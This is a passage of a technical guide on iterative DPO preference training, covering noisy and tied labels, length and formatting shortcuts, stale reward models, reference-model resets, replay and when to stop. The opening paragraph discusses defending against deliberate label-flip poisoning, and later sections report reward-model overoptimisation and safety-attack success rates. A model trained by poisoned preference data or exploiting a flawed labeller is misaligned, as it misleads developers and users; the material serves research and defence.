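To defend against deliberate tampering, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes the pairs whose two responses have the most distant feature vectors, after showing that the damage a flipped label can do grows with this distance. This limits what an attacker can achieve but discards the pairs that differ most, which often have the clearest labels. Ordinary annotation errors are concentrated among close pairs, so this filter is a poor choice unless there is reason to suspect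 an attack.

### Letting the labeller declare a tie

The losses described so far require every pair to have a winner. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) call it wasteful to discard ties and adapt two older statistical models that include them. In one, due to Rao and Kupper, the chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(m - \alpha)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin, and a tie is most likely when $m = 0$. Chen, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$, so that two equal responses tie half the time. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with a required margin of about 1.1 for pairs with a winner, and it pushes $m$ towards zero for ties.

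They tested it on translation and summarisation. For translation, they took 32 versions of each sentence and used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest quality scores as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the policy worse. With the tie-aware losses, the policy did about as well as one trained with DPO on the clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the reference model.

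The ties therefore didn't improve the translations, but leaving them out left the policy with strong, arbitrary preferences between equally good translations. On new tied pairs, the implicit margins of a policy trained only on clear pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the tie-aware policy. Ties are most useful for removing such preferences. Moya and colleagues show that if a tie appears equally often in both orders, its average gradient with respect to the margin $m$ is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so it has no average effect if the policy is already indifferent. Just after a reset, the margin is zero for every tie, so measuring margins against an older reference model is again the better way to choose which ties to include.

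### Reading the discard rate

With a fixed threshold, the share of pairs that a screen removes measures how close the two responses' scores tend to be. If the score difference between two responses has a standard deviation of 1, a minimum gap of 0.5 removes 38% of pairs. If the standard deviation halves, the same rule removes 68%. A rule that keeps the best half of the pairs always removes the same share, so the developer has to log the cut-off value instead.

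| Screen | What a rising rate may mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preferences | The responses are converging, or annotators have become stricter | Have annotators rate some old pairs again |
| Disagreement between labellers | More near-ties, or responses of a kind that one labeller judges badly | Read the disputed pairs with wide score gaps |
| CHES score | The responses are more alike, or training has changed the vectors | Score the same pairs with a frozen model |
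| Loss on held-out pairs | The new labels contradict one another or the older data | Compare the rate with and without the newest prompts |
| Weight reduced by a noise-tolerant loss | The labeller is getting worse, or the policy has learned a bias | Have an independent judge label a sample |
| Declared ties | The policy has become consistent on these prompts | Try harder prompts with the same labeller |

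## Removing pairs that differ only in style

DPO trains the policy on every difference between two responses, so the policy can learn little beyond style even from pairs with correct labels and wide score gaps. When developers widen a shrinking score gap by adding another model's responses or drawing more samples, they often widen differences in length, layout and tone too.

### How far DPO carries a small difference

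Geng and colleagues tested this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. They prepared responses with fixed numbers of headings and trained the model on them in different ways:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
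| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings on both sides | 6.1 |

After DPO training on pairs that favored three headings over two, a model turned nearly every word into a heading, even though it had already used more headings before training than any response in the pairs. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the model almost unchanged, so the increase came from the contrast within pairs and not from seeing headings.

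The DPO loss helps explain the size of the effect. Suppose the policy generalises from the pairs by adding the same amount to a response's log probability for each extra heading. To reach an implicit margin of $m$ on the three-over-two pairs, that amount must be $m/\beta$, so each extra heading multiplies a response's odds by $e^{m/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of only 0.5 gives a factor of about 148. The same factor applies to the tenth heading and the fiftieth, because the pairs contain no evidence that three is enough. Real models don't generalise this neatly, but a small difference that always favours the chosen response can have a large effect.

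### Safety training with another model's responses

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found signs of such a shortcut in safety training. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The 10,000 prompts, from a safety dataset, stayed the same, and only the source of the pairs changed. Their outcome measure was the attack success rate, the share of 100 harmful test requests that drew a response GPT-4o rated as most harmful on a five-point scale. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

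| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Policy's own | 56.5% |
| Larger open model | Policy's own | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | Policy's own | 53.8% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28.3% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | | 25.7% |
| Best from all eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22.2% |
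| Policy's own best | Policy's own worst | 14.3% |

Pairs written entirely by the policy gave the lowest rate for all six models. The training loss fell slowly on these pairs, but it dropped almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses.

A fast drop in loss is a bad sign because it shrinks the gradient weight. For a single pair, the weight equals $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$, so it falls from 0.5 at the start of the round to about 0.01 when the loss reaches 0.01. If the policy can recognise GPT-4o's phrasing, it can reach that loss before it has learned anything about safety. The pairs then have almost no weight, so the policy learns little from any useful safety information they contain.

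Better labels may also explain some of the improvement from about 55% to 14%, so the experiment doesn't isolate style as the cause. In the three worst rows, the source of each response determined which one was chosen. In the rows with a best and a worst response, a reward model compared the candidates. The drop from 22.2% to 14.3% measures the source's effect more fairly, since a reward model chose the pairs in both cases.

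In separate runs on 10,000 general prompts, the choice of source changed each model's average over five general benchmarks by at most two points, but some individual scores changed more. Compared with the policy's own pairs, the GPT-4o pairs lowered Mistral-7B-v0.3's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 43% to 37%, and raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 39% to 50%.

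### The linear-classifier test

Wang and colleagues measured how easily chosen and rejected responses could be told apart by training a linear classifier to label each response as one or the other. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so it succeeds only if the two groups differ in a fairly simple way. Their classifier separated GPT-4o's responses from the policy's own almost perfectly, but its scores for the policy's best and worst responses overlapped much more.

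They then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for all six models and every kind of pair. Safety was poor when the classifier could separate the responses very easily, best when separating them was moderately difficult, and somewhat worse again when it could hardly separate them. They suggest that very easy pairs teach superficial patterns and that very hard pairs carry a weak or inconsistent safety signal.

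This gives a developer a warning sign but no cut-off. High separability is a problem only if it comes from features that are irrelevant to the label. A classifier that uses the content of a response can succeed for a good reason, since refusals are easy to distinguish from harmful answers. In the safety experiment of Razin and colleagues, most of the pairs worth keeping combined one refusal with one non-refusal, and a linear classifier would probably separate those easily too.

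### Length over repeated rounds

Length is the best-documented shortcut, and it appears in human labels as well as automated ones. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) used a public dataset of judgments by 227 annotators, who preferred the longer response about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Training on these labels with DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5B Qwen model from 289 to 385 tokens, and those of Llama-3.1-8B from 310 to 378. Longer answers may be better, but *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found the same preference in clinical comparisons, where the longer winning responses were not necessarily better on the qualities that matter for patient safety.

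Repeated training can compound the effect, because each round starts from a policy that already writes longer responses. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, started from a Mistral-7B model that averaged 901 characters per response. An initial stage of DPO raised this to 1,409. After four rounds of training on the model's own responses, the average was 1,709 when a separate reward model labelled the pairs, and 2,412 when the policy labelled them using its own implicit rewards.

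A model can keep improving while its responses get longer. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's responses grew from 3,281 to 3,786 characters over three rounds, while its length-corrected win rate rose from 39.0% to 45.3%. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the responses of several other iterative methods reached 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third round, but their length-corrected win rates stalled. The correction is a statistical adjustment and doesn't establish that the extra text is useful, so a developer should also read some of the longer answers.

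### First check: a classifier that sees only surface features

The linear-classifier test is easier to interpret if the classifier has no access to the content. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) gave their classifier only 11 formatting features, such as the use of bold text and hash signs. They applied it to pairs in which a larger model wrote every chosen response and a smaller one wrote every rejected response. On mathematics problems, the classifier scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

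A short formula explains why such pairs are so easy to separate. Let $p_c$ be how often the model behind the chosen responses uses some feature, and $p_r$ how often the other model does. A classifier that sees only this feature orders a pair correctly with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 70% of the labels. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. Drawing each pair from a varied pool of models helps, because the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the rejected response. With nine models in the pool, three of four policies gained more than with a single pair of models, but much less than with judge-labelled data.

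Training on pairs from only two models also gave poor results. OLMo2-1B-SFT lost 0.14 points on average, whereas it gained 4.80 from pairs that many models had written and a judge had labelled. This conflicts with the earlier finding that labels based on model size can match a judge's. The reason is unclear because the policies, prompts and models behind the responses all differed, and Curci and colleagues did not test whether altering the style features restored performance.

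To run this check, a developer trains the classifier on some prompts and tests it on others, separately for each kind of task. Pooling the tasks can hide a shortcut. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of coding answers, while the smaller model uses them in 20% and 80%. If the pooled data has equal numbers of mathematics and coding answers, headings alone don't help predict which model wrote an answer, but within each task they predict 80% of the labels correctly.

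The classifier misses features that nobody listed, such as a characteristic opening phrase. It can also raise false alarms. For example, if a prompt asks for a table and only the chosen response has one, the table is a legitimate reason for the label. The classifier also doesn't show how strongly the policy will adopt a feature. The annotators in the *BA-DPO* data favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet DPO hardly changed how often the policy used Markdown.

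A high score shows that the dataset has a problem but not which pairs to remove. To test for formatting, the developer can strip the markup from both responses and have the labeller compare them again. If the preference disappears, the pair probably differs only in style, and the developer can remove it. No similar test exists for length, because shortening a response also removes content.

### Second check: matching length and format

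*Olmo 3* shows why length and quality are hard to separate. The developers first updated the models that wrote the responses, but the new data worked no better than the old, apparently because all the new responses were good. They then added weaker models to the pool and always rejected the worst response, which raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 57.4. But the chosen responses were often much longer than the rejected ones, by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model had judged.

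The developers therefore kept only conversational pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. After DPO, the policy was more concise but scored lower on mathematics. After the next stage, reinforcement learning, it was better overall than a policy trained without the limit. The developers suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens available for each response in that stage.

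However, even a small difference can predict the label if it consistently favors the chosen response. If the chosen response is always 90 tokens longer, every pair passes the filter and length still predicts every label. In the heading experiment, a difference of one heading was enough. A stricter rule keeps equal numbers of pairs with a longer chosen response and pairs with a longer rejected one, but it can discard most of the data. If the chosen response were longer in 82 of 100 pairs, roughly the proportion Curci and colleagues found for their Qwen models, the rule would keep at most 36.

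Ferrara and colleagues keep all the pairs and correct the loss instead. They add a term $b$ to the implicit margin $m$, so the gradient weight becomes $\sigma(-m-b)$. The term is positive if only the chosen response has the favoured feature, negative if only the rejected one has it, and zero otherwise. Suppose the longer response wins 69% of the time, which corresponds to a $b$ of 0.8. At the start of a round, pairs with a longer chosen response have a weight of 0.31 and the others have a weight of 0.69. Multiplying each weight by its share of the pairs gives 0.69 × 0.31 for both groups, so the pushes towards and away from length balance. In practice, the method removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added.

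The labels alone can't determine how much of a preference for length to remove. Adding a constant to the true quality of every long response and subtracting it from every annotator's bias toward length leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no amount of voting data resolves this ambiguity, so someone has to decide how long the answers should be.

Suppressing one feature can also strengthen another. An existing length penalty for DPO, at its published strength, cut the 0.5B model's answers to 138 tokens but raised its use of Markdown from 62% to 70%. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a more harmful side effect when they added a length penalty to GRPO. Responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy stated its answers with more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without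 the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

A survey of 30 published corrections found that none came with enough evidence to rule out the possibility that the policy had replaced one shortcut with another. The same paper proves that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out, because the new shortcut may appear only in what the trained policy writes. After matching the pairs for length, a developer should therefore measure confidence, flattery and accuracy in fresh responses from the policy.

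Even careful matching may not solve the main problem. In one of their safety datasets, Wang and colleagues separately matched average lengths, cleaned up the formatting, and kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. The attack success rate was 51% without these controls, 49% with matched lengths, 60% with cleaned formatting, and 53% with equal relevance. With 100 test requests, any of these differences could be due to chance. They never applied all three controls together, and lengths can still differ within pairs when the averages match, but the policy may well have been using some feature that none of the controls affected.

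### Third check: taking both responses from one model

When the same policy writes both responses under the same instructions, the responses share the same stylistic tendencies before labelling, so no feature can distinguish them by source. This removes the simplest shortcut in mixed-source pairs, which is to recognise the source instead of judging quality, and is consistent with the low attack success rates for the policy's own pairs.

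It doesn't remove the labeller's bias, as the growth in Kim and colleagues' experiment shows. Pairing the best and worst responses amplifies the effect of that bias. Suppose the labeller's score has a correlation of 0.3 with length among responses to one prompt, and both follow normal distributions. If the developer picks the best and worst of eight samples, the chosen response is longer in about 73% of pairs. With 200 samples, it is longer in about 89%. Drawing more samples to widen a shrinking gap therefore also strengthens the length shortcut.

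Length penalties helped little in that setting, reducing the average response only from 1,709 characters to 1,689 with one method and 1,613 with another. Kim and colleagues instead tried to keep the mix of preferred qualities the same in every round. They used GPT-4o to infer which qualities, such as clarity or conciseness, had decided the original human preferences. They then used a classifier to assign suitable qualities to each new prompt in the original proportions, and instructed the policy to write responses with those qualities. After four rounds, responses averaged 1,187 characters, and the length-corrected win rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.1% for ordinary iterative DPO.

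Using a single source also excludes good answers the policy can't yet write, and it leaves more near-ties as the policy becomes more consistent.

### Fourth check: changing only the property being judged

The most direct way to avoid a shortcut is to make the two responses differ only in the property that the label rewards. For example, an answer that gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 100 °C could be paired with an otherwise identical copy that gives it as 90 °C. Geng and colleagues suggest making pairs by corrupting existing responses or by having people lightly edit weak ones, though they did not test either. *Olmo 3* applies the idea loosely in its multi-turn pairs, which differ only in the last reply of the conversation.

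A less exact method is to select existing pairs by how much they differ in the intended property. Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate solutions on five aspects of reasoning. The method worked most consistently when they selected the pairs that differed most in how well each step followed from the previous one, and as few as 5,000 selected pairs could match the full set of 16,500. But selecting pairs this way doesn't hold other properties constant, so they may still differ in style.

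If a language model writes every rejected response by minimally editing the chosen one, traces of its editing can become a new shortcut for telling the two apart. Making half of the edits improvements and half corruptions prevents this, because the edited version is then chosen as often as it is rejected. Near-copies are also prone to likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable during training, so the developer should monitor its probability. Edited pairs also cover only the mistakes that someone thought to introduce, which may not be the ones the policy makes.

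Pairs that differ by one small edit are useful for testing the labeller even if they never enter training. The developer changes a feature that shouldn't matter and counts how often the labeller prefers each version. Ferrara and colleagues ended responses with signatures that suggested the writer's gender and race, and simulated annotators who on average favoured certain names. When two responses differed only in the name, the one suggesting the favoured racial group won about 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased labeller. A few hundred such pairs are enough to detect a bias of that size before the policy learns it.

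## Between rounds: what to update and when to stop

### Why the labeller ages

A labeller that works well before the first round may fail a few rounds later if it isn't updated. A reward model learns from comparisons between the responses available at the time. Training then moves the policy towards responses that score highly, so the reward model has to judge text unlike its training data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give this shift as the reason for collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model in every round.

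Nie and colleagues measured the effect at Meta in late 2024. They trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to a certain date, and tested them on four batches of annotators' choices. These are the accuracies for static data, in which annotators judged the last reply of an existing conversation:

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
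|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On interactive data, in which annotators chatted with the model, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%, where 50% is chance. Retraining raised it to between 63% and 67%.

The September model had already lost 15 points on the October batch, collected less than a month later, and did no worse on the December batch. A reward model that is one batch out of date may therefore be almost as unreliable as one that is three batches behind. If the errors were random and the annotators always right, labels with 56% accuracy would reduce the average DPO update to 12% of its size with error-free labels, compared with 48% at 74% accuracy. The policy's progress may not be the only cause of the drop, since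 the users' conversations also changed.

Adding new comparisons to the old ones did not reduce accuracy on the earlier batches. Nie and colleagues attribute this to annotation guidelines that hardly changed. Wolf and colleagues also found that training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, including using only the latest round. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model took the place of human annotators. Gains still shrank after three rounds for most methods.

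### Telling a failing labeller from responses that no longer differ

An accuracy of 55% could mean that the labeller misses real differences or that there are hardly any to find. Meta's October reward model scored 55.5% on the December batch and its December reward model scored 74.2%, so the responses in that batch did differ in ways that a reward model could learn.

A developer who hasn't yet retrained the labeller can ask several people to judge the same pairs, because a single judgement per pair is so noisy that it can hide an improvement in the labeller. When Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs on which three annotators had agreed, its accuracy stayed at 59.0% against single, randomly chosen judgements but rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs with unanimous judgements. If annotators are right 60% of the time and their errors are independent of the labeller's, a labeller that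 improves from 60% to 80% accuracy agrees with them 56% of the time instead of 52%.

The rate of unanimity also helps show whether to replace the labeller. Three people who guess at random all agree on 25% of pairs. If unanimity on fresh pairs is close to that figure, people can't see a difference either, and a new labeller won't help. If unanimity is well above 25% but the labeller often contradicts the unanimous verdicts, the labeller is at fault. With 300 unanimous pairs, the labeller's measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 2.9 points, which is small enough to tell 55% from 70%.

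A labeller can also fail when its scores are high. The twelfth version of Meta's chat model had a 70.7% win rate over the previous version on user conversations, as judged by a reward model. The usual range was 50% to 65%. On internal conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. In a test with real users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and another barely changed. Nie and colleagues have since kept the win rate on user conversations below 65% and aimed for 60%. That limit is based largely on one failure, but a large gap between win rates on two sets of conversations is a warning sign in any system.

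### When the policy is its own labeller

A policy that labels its own responses can learn from them only if it is better at judging responses than at writing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage as the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the responses the model accepts as correct minus the accuracy of all its responses.

Suppose a policy answers correctly 60% of the time, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The accepted answers are then 73% correct, 13 points above the policy's overall accuracy. If the policy reaches 90% accuracy and its acceptance rates stay the same, the gap falls to 4 points because few errors remain. If it instead accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers, the gap is zero whatever its accuracy. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to measure the two acceptance rates separately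 on a sample with known answers.

Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own accepted answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. The chance that many samples would include at least one correct answer also fell, which suggests that the models were losing correct answers they rarely gave. In single-round tests with separate judges, the gap was larger when the judge was more capable and smaller when the model writing the answers was, so a fixed judge should become less useful as the policy improves.

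These are 2024 models, but *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar limit. Self-training made a 4B model more reliable on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but without correct answers from outside, it couldn't generate a good enough signal to learn to solve puzzles with six to eight. Self-trained models of 12B and above came closer to the results of training with outside answers.

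### Keeping or resetting the reference model

The choice of reference model determines how far the policy can drift. Suppose the reward $r$ never changes and every round reaches the exact optimum of the penalised objective. With a fixed reference model, repeating the round changes nothing, because the optimum stays where it was. If the developer resets the reference to the latest policy each time, $T$ rounds give

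$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,T r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The penalty limits drift within each round but not the total across rounds, so four rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ permit as much drift as one round at 0.025.

Each reset also returns the implicit margins to zero. But as long as $\beta$ stays the same, a pair's margins from successive rounds add up to its margin against the original model, so a developer who saves every checkpoint can still recover the total.

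Keeping the reference model fixed can stop learning too early. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) points to pairs whose chosen response is extremely unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the rejected response starts with a log probability 100 higher than the chosen one's, and training closes 60 of that gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit margin is then 6 and the gradient weight is about 0.002, so learning from the pair nearly stops while the policy still favours the rejected response by 40. Resetting the reference model to the current policy restores the weight to 0.5.

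There is also a theoretical argument for resets in reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a basic policy gradient method can make coverage exponentially worse while the average reward rises. The paper measures coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best possible response.

For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, and probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. The gradient for each response's raw score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.765, which gives +0.024, +0.130 and −0.153. Because the second response is much more likely than the best one, its score rises far more. After a small step, once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the best response is less likely than before. The exact optimum at $\beta =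 1$ would have raised its probability from 10% to 12%, so the drop comes from the path the gradient takes.

A penalty tied to the original model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty lets coverage collapse. Resets allow a strong penalty in every round, because many small changes to the policy can still add up to a large one. Huang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets avoid the problem if the policy is a linear model on fixed features. They don't analyse DPO, and their reward is always correct.

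With an unreliable labeller, letting the policy move further from the original model is risky, because a reset makes earlier mistakes part of the new starting point, as Fu and Xue warn. There are several compromises. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes TR-DPO, which regularly moves the reference model's parameters a fraction of the way towards the policy's. If that fraction is 10%, the original model still makes up 35% of the reference after ten updates. Nie and colleagues also use a moving average in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference model and the optimiser's stored state only when validation scores fall sharply, or when progress stalls and the KL divergence jumps.

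Another option is to restart each round from the initial model and train it on the newest data. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, traits such as misanthropy did not grow over repeated DPO cycles that restarted this way. Wolf and colleagues also found restarting robust, whereas policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early mistakes. But restarting limits how far the policy can improve.

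Few studies directly compare fixed and reset references. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites one, for a method called M-DPO, in which an updated reference worked better. Resetting seems the better default for a developer whose labeller is retrained each round, with a $\beta$ that is not too small and a running record of how far the model has drifted from the original.

### Replaying older pairs

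Replay means mixing pairs from earlier training into each new round, so that the policy doesn't forget what it learned from them. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tests replay in a method called DICE, which starts from a model already trained with DPO and needs no outside labeller. In each round, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. DICE scores each response by its implicit reward, using the previous round's model as the reference, and subtracts a penalty for length. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. DICE then adds a share of the original pairs, resets the reference model and runs DPO.

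The length penalty reduced how much longer the chosen responses were than the rejected ones, from an average of 1,031 characters to 21. For Zephyr-7B trained without replay, the penalty also raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%.

The original pairs came from UltraFeedback. The paper treats them as human preference data, although GPT-4 supplied the labels in that dataset. The table gives the length-corrected win rate in the better of two rounds:

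| Share of original pairs | Zephyr-7B (12.7% before) | Llama-3-8B (18.2% before) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| 10% | – | 27.6% |
| 25% | 17.9% | 24.8% |
| 50% | 20.7% | 23.6% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 13.4% | 22.5% |

The best share was 50% for one model and 10% for the other, and the gains over no replay were only 1.8 and 0.6 points. The win rates behind these gains each have a standard error of about 1.5 points. On Arena-Hard, the best share for Llama-3-8B did no better than no replay. The experiment gives clearer evidence against using old pairs alone, since Zephyr-7B's win rate fell below 5% in its second round of training on them, with or without a reset. Old comparisons seem much more useful for retraining a reward model than for retraining the policy.

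In a third round, DICE's win rate fell from 20.7% to 14.0% for Zephyr-7B and from 27.6% to 20.6% for Llama-3-8B. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts may have been partly to blame. The reference model used for scoring may also have contributed. In the first round, the implicit reward reflected what the model had learned from UltraFeedback, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of a sample of new pairs. By the third round, it reflected only the change made in the second, much of which came from the policy's own labels. Scoring against the model from before the first DPO run would keep the original preferences in the reward, but this wasn't tested.

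### What theory predicts when the policy shapes its own data

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. Its exact solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,w(y)/\beta},$$

where $w(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn at random from the source of the training data. The solution thus depends on which other responses were sampled.

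Suppose people prefer response A to B, and A to C, 51% of the time, but always prefer B to C. A beats both of the others, but if the data contain equal numbers of each response, A wins 50.7% of its comparisons and B wins 66.3% (counting a comparison with itself as half a win), so B gains more probability. If C makes up only 1% of the data and A makes up 60%, A wins more often than B. Sampling from an improved policy can therefore correct a ranking that weak responses had distorted. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the ranking is correct for any sampling distribution. But if a few good responses differ clearly in quality and are all much better than the many poor ones, sampling the better responses more often widens the differences in probability among the good ones.

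They then let the policy influence the next round. Let $\lambda$ be the share of training responses that come from the current policy, and let $\rho$ be how closely the reference model follows it, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a full reset. If preferences go round in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each response beating the next with probability $\tfrac12 + c$, the policy keeps oscillating when

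$$\rho^2 + \frac{c^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

With a full reset, the policy therefore always oscillates if any of the data are on-policy. With $c = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and only on-policy data, it oscillates even if the reference model is fixed. If half the data come from a fixed source, the policy settles as long as $\rho$ is below about 0.8.

With consistently ordered preferences and a full reset, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the single best response. This may be what the developer wants for a question with one right answer, but it also ends the training signal because every sample is then the same. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse, although the policy still becomes more concentrated as $\lambda$ rises or $\beta$ falls.

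The analysis covers one prompt with a short list of possible responses, preferences that never change, and an exact solution in every round. Chen and colleagues show that DPO behaves similarly under these conditions. Their simulations used four responses per prompt and ran for 3,000 rounds, whereas most experiments with language models stop after three or four. They also created the circular preferences by comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, so the simulations don't show how common circular preferences are. The direction of each effect is more useful than the thresholds. Mixing in outside data, raising $\beta$ and holding the reference model back all slow the narrowing of responses.

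Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about training without any outside feedback. In their model, the reward for a response is its log probability under the current policy, and the reference model is reset every round. The exact update is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, a policy that splits 60:40 between two answers moves to 69:31, then 84:16, then 96:4 over three rounds. If the less likely answer was the right one, training has nearly eliminated it.

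Their guarantee concerns this kind of confidence and not correctness. It bounds how often the final policy gives its own most likely response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. With $n$ samples per round, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound after $T$ rounds is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

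Here $\kappa_0$ is the average of one over the probability of the initial policy's most likely response, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between a most likely response and the runner-up, and $c$ is now the lowest probability of any most likely response during the run. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round must fail on some hard problems, at a rate that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. They conclude that iteration works because the influence of a poor initial model fades exponentially.

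That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Since $c$ covers the initial policy too, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the fading term is never larger than the constant one and further rounds can at most halve the bound. The proof also assumes that training can reach the exact optimum. Real self-rewarding systems usually have the policy grade its own responses, which at least makes it possible to reject a likely but wrong answer.

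### When to stop

Training that relies on the policy's own judgement tends to stop producing gains after two or three rounds, but repeated training can help for longer when it has new data. At Meta, where each version brought new conversations and new human judgements, seven of the eight publicly released models increased engagement, and the fourteenth version brought one of the largest gains. Fresh prompts alone also helped. In a test with real users, prompts from the latest model's conversations raised one measure of engagement by 10.6% compared with prompts from earlier versions. It is therefore worth finding out which part of the loop has gone stale before ending a run. The checks below go from the most urgent to the most expensive.

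1. Compare the new policy with the best earlier checkpoint on held-out prompts, using a judge that supplied none of the labels. If the training labeller reports a large gain and the independent judge a loss, return to the earlier checkpoint and replace or retrain the labeller.
2. Have three people judge a few hundred fresh pairs. If they agree with one another but not with the labeller, it needs retraining on old and new comparisons together. If the policy is the labeller, bring in an outside judge or an automatic checker.
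3. If the three people can't agree either, read the responses. When nearly all are good, the prompts are used up, and the next round needs harder or more recent ones.
4. When the responses are alike but poor, the policy can't produce the contrast itself. Another model has to write some of the responses, or the policy needs supervised fine-tuning on good answers first.
5. Try the remedy in a short training run before paying for a full round. If new prompts, a retrained labeller and another response source each fail to produce a gain larger than the measurement error, stop and keep the best checkpoint, which may not be the last.

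In the final check, a lead of one or two points over the earlier checkpoint on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is within the measurement error and doesn't justify another round. With a larger set of held-out prompts, the developer can detect smaller gains, but then has to decide whether they are worth the cost of the labels.
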